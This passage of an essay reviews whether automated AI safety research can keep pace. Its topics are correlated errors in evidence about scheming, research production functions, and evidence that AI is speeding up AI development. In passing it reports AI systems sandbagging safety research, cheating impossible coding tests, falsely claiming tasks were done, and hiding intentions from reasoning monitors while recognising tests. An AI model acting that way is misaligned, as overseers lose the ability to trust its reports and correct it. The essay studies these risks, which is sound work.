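Bowkis and colleagues focus on that estimate, which they call an overall safety assessment. It gives the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The estimate has to be calibrated, so about 1% of the models given a 1% risk of scheming should turn out to be schemers.

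They are concerned about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. They assume for the sake of argument that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Sabotage is a separate danger, and a deployed model has reportedly underperformed covertly on safety research tasks. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since people would then at least know they had failed.

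The argument begins with hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The most important are deciding what a proxy shows about a model's real disposition, combining evidence, and choosing research directions. Agents trained on human judgments of these tasks learn to repeat the flaws in those judgments.

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They abandoned this idea after an experiment in 1887 and the theory of relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because the first sign that an assessment was too optimistic could be a dangerous model already in use. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable, where a mistake usually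 means a failed training run that the lab can repeat.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make such errors too, but give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find.

The first is optimization pressure. Training agents to satisfy reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removes nine-tenths of the obvious ones. The papers are better, with 8 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones left, but the share of errors that a reviewer will probably miss has risen from 20% to 71%. A reviewer who sees far fewer mistakes than before may also trust the papers too much.

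Agents can also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might test whether a model schemes and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who knew about the problem could fix it in seconds.

Correlated errors also make results harder to check. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so asking a second copy to check the first may not help. As the volume of research grows, reviewers have less time for each paper and may miss connections between papers. Finally, aligning a very advanced AI might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

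Some of these reasons have more support than others. Experiments provide some evidence for optimization pressure and correlation, since agents have tried to game their scores and teams of copies have converged on the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Those conditions are extreme, though, and people could detect the cheating. Arguments beyond human understanding are a problem for future systems.

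The danger grows when agents design the measures as well as improve the scores. If an agent invents a test for honesty with a hidden flaw, every later project that uses the test will inherit the flaw.

### When sound results add up to a wrong answer

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. If we treat the papers as independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they may all fail for the same reason.

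Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming before anyone reads the ten studies, and each study would give a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model were safe and 40% of the time if it were scheming. If all ten results are reassuring and the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

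Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass each study as often as a safe one. The odds against scheming fall to about 10 to 1, and the probability of scheming rises to about 9%. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would hardly change that probability, because they could not rule out that the theory is wrong. Even if each paper included a statement that its result depends on the theory, a reader who multiplied the results together would still be far too confident.

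A standard formula from statistics gives the effective number of results whose errors overlap. Like the invented numbers, it is only an illustration here and does not come from Bowkis and colleagues. If n results are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho), then averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

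If the correlation ρ between results is 0.2, 100 results count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. As the number of results grows, this effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

| Number of results | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Two studies can agree because both are right, so agreement alone does not show that their errors are correlated. But if their errors are correlated, the second study does less to correct the first. If a factory set two thermometers a degree too high, for example, reading the second would not correct the first.

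Returns to effort can therefore disappear even when agents keep producing sound papers. If the results' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the first ten results are worth 3.6 independent ones, the next 90 add 1.2, and the next 900 add less than 0.2. After a hundred results from one method, a second hundred from the same method would raise the effective number of independent results from 4.8 to 4.9, while a second hundred from a method with unrelated errors would raise it to 9.6.

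Nobody knows the correlation for alignment research, and 0.2 is an arbitrary choice. A single figure is also too simple. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to three sources: the agents, the human reviewers, and the assumptions and methods a whole field shares. Hiring reviewers with different backgrounds might reduce the errors that come from reviewers without affecting the other two sources. The formula also compares papers only two at a time, so it leaves out any dependence that appears only in larger groups.

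The correlation can also change suddenly. For example, many studies might assume that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training. These studies could be reliable for years and then all fail at once when a new model learns to influence its training. A correlation estimated from older models would not predict this.

### Whether better checking can keep up

One could reply that human research has the same faults. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies centered on language models, which could not fully reproduce any of the studies whose code ran. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains systematic errors. They say only that AI research might contain more of them after review, and they have no direct comparison of the two.

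Carlsmith points out that people often have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and less reason to think so about an AI. But an agent can leave a complete record of every command it ran, and few human labs keep one as complete. The judge in *Into the Unknown* could compare each paper with such a record. Invented results and misreported numbers may therefore become easier to catch in automated research than in human research. A complete record is much less useful when the experiment ran as described but measured the wrong thing.

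Another reply is that researchers can develop better measures for many safety problems. Carlsmith notes that they can already measure sycophancy, reward hacking and several other faults, which moves work on them into the easiest grade. Anthropic's August study measured ten faults, and its held-out tests and separate audits caught some of the cases where a score rose without much real improvement. Every problem that researchers can measure well leaves reviewers more time for the rest. But researchers cannot tell from a set of good measures which faults it misses, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will do so when the stakes are real, so work on those questions remains hard to supervise.

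Scalable oversight, which usually splits a hard judgment into easier ones, might help people with these questions. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. The answers will also be probabilities with overlapping errors, and existing methods have no good way to combine them. In a debate, for instance, a judge can reject a logical argument after finding one false step, but an estimate of risk seldom depends on a single step.

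The first obstacle is a matter of degree, since splitting up a judgment helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The second is more basic. Safety engineers in other industries map how their pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing the same, but a map can include only the connections that someone has thought of.

They also propose reducing the amount of evidence that people have to read. An agent could simply pick out the most important papers, but then everything depends on its choice. More ambitiously, an agent could periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work has found. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with more accurate predictions indicating better compression. People could then check a handful of papers closely instead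 of skimming thousands.

This would address the shortage of reviewers' time more directly than any of the other proposals, and it would leave fewer overlapping results to combine. But the score rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they are right, so if a thousand papers share a mistake, a perfect compression will contain it too. People might find the mistake more easily in five papers than in a thousand, but only if the shorter version still shows the assumption behind it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. Running it on both the full collection and the compressed version would show whether compression makes the errors easier to find.

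## Whether returns can last from one generation of models to the next

Anthropic's longest experiments lasted a week, and the agents ran on the same model throughout. Over several years, labs build better models, which are better at safety research but also have to be made safe themselves. Automated safety research could therefore improve every year and still fall further behind what is needed to make the newest models safe.

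### When progress feeds on itself

In the research production function, dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^(1−β), research effort S comes from outside. AI research on AI is different because its output adds to its workforce. Let A measure the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as good does twice as much research on those chips, S is proportional to A, and

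dA/dt = k · A^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k · A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| λ | β | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
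| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 42 months | 20 years |

Progress compounds in this way when the ratio λ/β is above 1. Epoch AI's estimate for chess software is slightly below 1, and its rougher estimates for other software are above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the compounding case self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. AI does all the research in every row of the table, but progress still slows down in the last row, so automating all the research is not enough to guarantee self-sustaining acceleration.

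Two of the paper's nine authors discuss its limits in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and they describe their parameter estimates as very loose. An acceleration could fade for lack of data, compute or experiments, or because AI improves at only a few research skills. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

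*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 its effect fades. According to the paper, the speed of progress does not show which case applies. A lab below the threshold can move fast because its research is productive to begin with, and a lab can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

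### Why safety research depends on outside effort

A better treatment for sycophancy does not give a lab more agents. Safety research gains researchers mainly when models become more capable, when the lab buys more chips, or when it gives safety a larger share of them. In the production function, effort therefore still comes from outside, and in the long run safety knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort:

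yearly growth factor of knowledge = (yearly growth factor of effort)^(λ/β)

Suppose effort grows tenfold a year and λ has the pessimistic value of 0.4. Knowledge then grows about 2.5-fold a year if β is 1 and about 1.6-fold if β is 2. After five years, effort is 100,000 times as large, while knowledge is 100 times as large if β is 1 and 10 times as large if β is 2.

Tenfold growth has a recent precedent. In October 2026, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). That pace cannot last long, because agents need chips and computing capacity takes years to add. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the company's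 computing power today reflects decisions he made in 2024.

Giving safety a larger share of the effort raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers moving from other areas. If total safety effort, including agents, jumped once by 77%, knowledge would eventually be 26% higher than otherwise if β is 1, or 12% higher if β is 2. Either way, the field would be about three months ahead, because effort that grows tenfold a year rises by 77% every three months.

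These figures only illustrate the mechanism. The estimates of λ and β by Epoch AI and by Bloom and colleagues come from chess programs, computer chips and whole economies, not from safety research. Safety knowledge also has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can change β a great deal.

### Models that align their successors

Safety research may have a loop of its own, in which a well-aligned model does more honest and careful alignment work on the next model, which then does better work on the one after. Jan Leike at Anthropic is counting on something like this. He does not think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves, but Transformer reports that he considers it a "much easier" goal to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Opus 4.8 was a small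 step in this direction.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that such work might lead to models that help decide how they should change, whereas ordinary training pushes a model toward a target without its involvement. This would apply the model's full intelligence to the task, but the model must already care enough about being aligned and be honest enough with itself, and people have no reliable way to confirm either.

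The same loop can pass on faults. In Transformer's example, an instruction to check work carefully could turn, over several generations, into making work look carefully checked. How much this matters depends on the share of faults that survive each step. Suppose every generation adds ten new faults and passes on half of those it inherited. The total then settles at 20. If each generation passes on nine-tenths, the total settles at 100, and if it passes on all of them, the total never stops growing. Nobody knows the real proportion. Measuring it would require finding faults that both the models and their human reviewers tend to miss.

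### A target that moves

The amount of safety knowledge people need also changes. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could only reply with text, so it could fail only in what it wrote. Models that operate computers for hours can fail in ways no earlier model could. Leike said in January 2026 that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman.

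Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, improved on familiar faults but brought new difficulties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, that the model hallucinates less than a third as often as before and resists prompt injection about as well as any model. But it is much more aware of when it is being tested, and it can often hide its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning, although hiding them makes it worse at hard tasks. He finds mixed evidence on whether this awareness distorts the test results. If it does, part of the measured improvement may come from the model behaving well because it recognizes a test.

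Experiments are likely to slow too, because some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. In the production function, slower experiments lower θ, the scale factor. If β is 1 and θ halves every year, the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the earlier example falls to about 1.26-fold, even though effort still grows tenfold.

Whether that is enough depends on how fast the need grows. Suppose knowledge exactly meets the need today and the need triples every year. Researchers would see their field advance every year, but after three years knowledge would cover about 59% of the need if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and about 15% if it grew 1.6-fold.

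Cotton-Barratt argued in an earlier essay that the "safety tax", the amount developers must invest in safety relative to capabilities to stay safe, peaks with mild to moderate superintelligence. Such systems could do enormous harm, and the methods for aligning them would still be new. He expects the tax to be low for the first systems that roughly match people, because they would struggle to build an independent power base or to hide inside a lab that was watching for them. He also expects it to be low for very advanced systems, because slightly weaker ones will already have worked out much of the theory of how to align them.

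In this account, returns to safety research only have to last until the necessary tax has peaked, and findings that arrive later are much less valuable. The peak is higher if labs learn to automate capabilities research first, and lower if they automate safety research first. Cotton-Barratt thinks one field is most likely to get far ahead of the other in the middle period, because AI may by then be superhuman at some kinds of research and not at others.

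He is not very confident in this picture. The last part is the most doubtful, since it assumes that very advanced systems will be good at philosophical questions, such as recognizing which directions are safer. One reader put the chance of this at only 30% to 40%, even for systems that are trying to do what people want, unless developers make a special effort. Models have improved fastest on questions with clearly right or wrong answers, which are rare in philosophy.

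### Whether capabilities research speeds up first

Another forum study compared the two fields area by area. Its author asked which kinds of AI research would be the first to go ten times faster because of AI, and rated five areas of safety and five of capabilities from 1 to 10 on seven factors. The factors were the length of tasks, the need for original insight, the amount of training data, the quality of feedback, dependence on compute, the risk of sabotage by a scheming AI, and companies' incentives. A higher score means that automation should help more. Feedback and compute had the largest weights:

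| Research area | Quality of feedback | Freedom from compute limits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
| **Safety average** | 3.4 | 8.1 | 5.21 |
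| Pre-training algorithms | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Post-training methods | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Data generation | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Efficiency of training and use | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools) | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| **Capabilities average** | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.45 |

The author concluded that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speedup before most areas of safety research. The method was subjective and took about a week. The author averaged their own ratings with those of three AI models, giving their own more weight. The scores rank the areas but can't be converted into dates or speeds.

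The ranking is also fragile. Poor feedback lowers safety's overall average by about 1.2 points, but its lighter dependence on compute raises it by about 1.1. Most of the remaining gap comes from the need for insight, the risk of scheming and weaker commercial incentives. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to about 0.15. The right weight depends on how far extra agents can make up for scarce chips, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If chips are the tighter limit, safety research loses less than capabilities research.

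One reader also objected that the study treats scheming as a moderate drag on every safety area. The reader argued that either the AIs are scheming, which would be very damaging, or they aren't, in which case safety might keep pace. The author replied that removing the factor would not change the conclusion.

The same reader thought the study was wrong about task length. As models master tasks that take weeks, capabilities researchers need either weeks or a faster proxy to find out whether a change helped. Safety researchers already rely on proxies, many of which take only minutes or hours to run. This is a reasonable point about current safety experiments, but it does not apply to faults that appear only when a model works independently for a long time.

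A third objection was that some safety work benefits from quantity. A researcher training monitors to catch sabotage can use thousands of mediocre examples of it, but mediocre ideas for pre-training are not much use even in the thousands. The author agreed that such safety work should have better returns to cheap agents than the averages imply.

Cotton-Barratt expects alignment experiments to be automated at about the same time as capabilities experiments, without any special effort, because running them takes nearly the same skills. He sees more need for work that complements those experiments, particularly conceptual research that improves decisions about what to measure. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a checkable sign of progress. To help automate it, he suggests collecting training data, building benchmarks, and finding ways to learn more from existing conceptual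 research. He warns that the same progress could contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably worth making.

On this view, an average across safety research hides the main problem. Agents could raise alignment scores as quickly as other agents raise capability scores, while people still decide at their own pace what the alignment scores should measure.

### How much AI is already speeding up AI research

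Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main evidence. DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than three-quarters of the code, but about 88% of changes needed human work. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to investment and compute.

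In a late November interview, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of Google's releases to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Google had released three more Gemini 4 models alongside Argon by then, so the pace may have changed since the October figures. But Kavukcuoglu was giving his opinion rather than a new measurement, and a chief executive competing with two rivals has reason to sound optimistic. Pichai said in October that Google was "pretty far from the end state", with agents working alongside researchers rather than replacing them.

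The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, without AI the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

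METR considers that 80% very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Without that evidence, outsiders can't choose between METR's explanation and that of the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. According to Naam's summary of their analysis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

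In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Even a true twelvefold increase in effort would make the company's research only 2.7 times as fast if λ is 0.4.

A doubled pace does not show that λ exceeds β, because a single large increase in effort would also double the pace for a while, before growth slowed again as ideas became harder to find. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising while staff and compute stay the same, but no leading lab is holding them constant.

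Inside OpenAI, agents are improving quickly on real research tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. The company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for some of the rise.

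Naam reaches a much less impressive conclusion from the same kind of data by requiring 80% reliability. At that standard, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks are more than 30 times higher for both. He also finds that the actual figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The two measures are consistent, since an agent that succeeds at half of its three-hour tasks can still fail at many short ones. An agent that fails a fifth of its 16-minute tasks needs frequent checking, which limits how much unsupervised effort a lab can add.

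### The assumption that divides the forecasts

Forecasts of what happens next vary widely. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that most of the researchers Gladstone AI interviewed for a report, including some at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. METR said it saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it lacked confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

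Forethought, the research group that published Cotton-Barratt's analysis, has estimated that full automation of AI research, if it happens, has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one. That would require either high enough returns to software research for progress to keep compounding or a very large initial jump in research effort from automation. In an earlier survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would speed up threefold by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's range for Anthropic's speedup in October 2026 is 1.3 to 3 times, so its upper end already reaches threefold.

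Much of the disagreement is about whether success on work that a computer can check carries over to work that takes judgment. Mowshowitz extrapolates from an index of checkable tasks, while Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks and miss the messiness of real work. Both sides have some evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than recruited experts on eight open-ended research tasks. But in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents tried to answer researchers' unpublished questions, and those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed directions that the researchers found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data.

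Optimists and sceptics about alignment disagree about how much evidence good behavior in one generation of models provides about the next. Leike is encouraged that each new generation has been better aligned than the last. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, replies that good behavior in a chatbot or a limited assistant is very little evidence about a more capable system that works independently.

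If judgment carries over, the models that accelerate capabilities research could also do conceptual alignment research, and the share of compute that labs give to safety would matter a great deal. If it doesn't carry over at all, the pace of both fields will still depend on people, which leaves more time. The case in between is the most dangerous for safety, because agents could keep improving training efficiency, where feedback is clear, with little judgment. Each gain would produce more capable models, while work on alignment theory would have to wait for people to decide what counts as progress.
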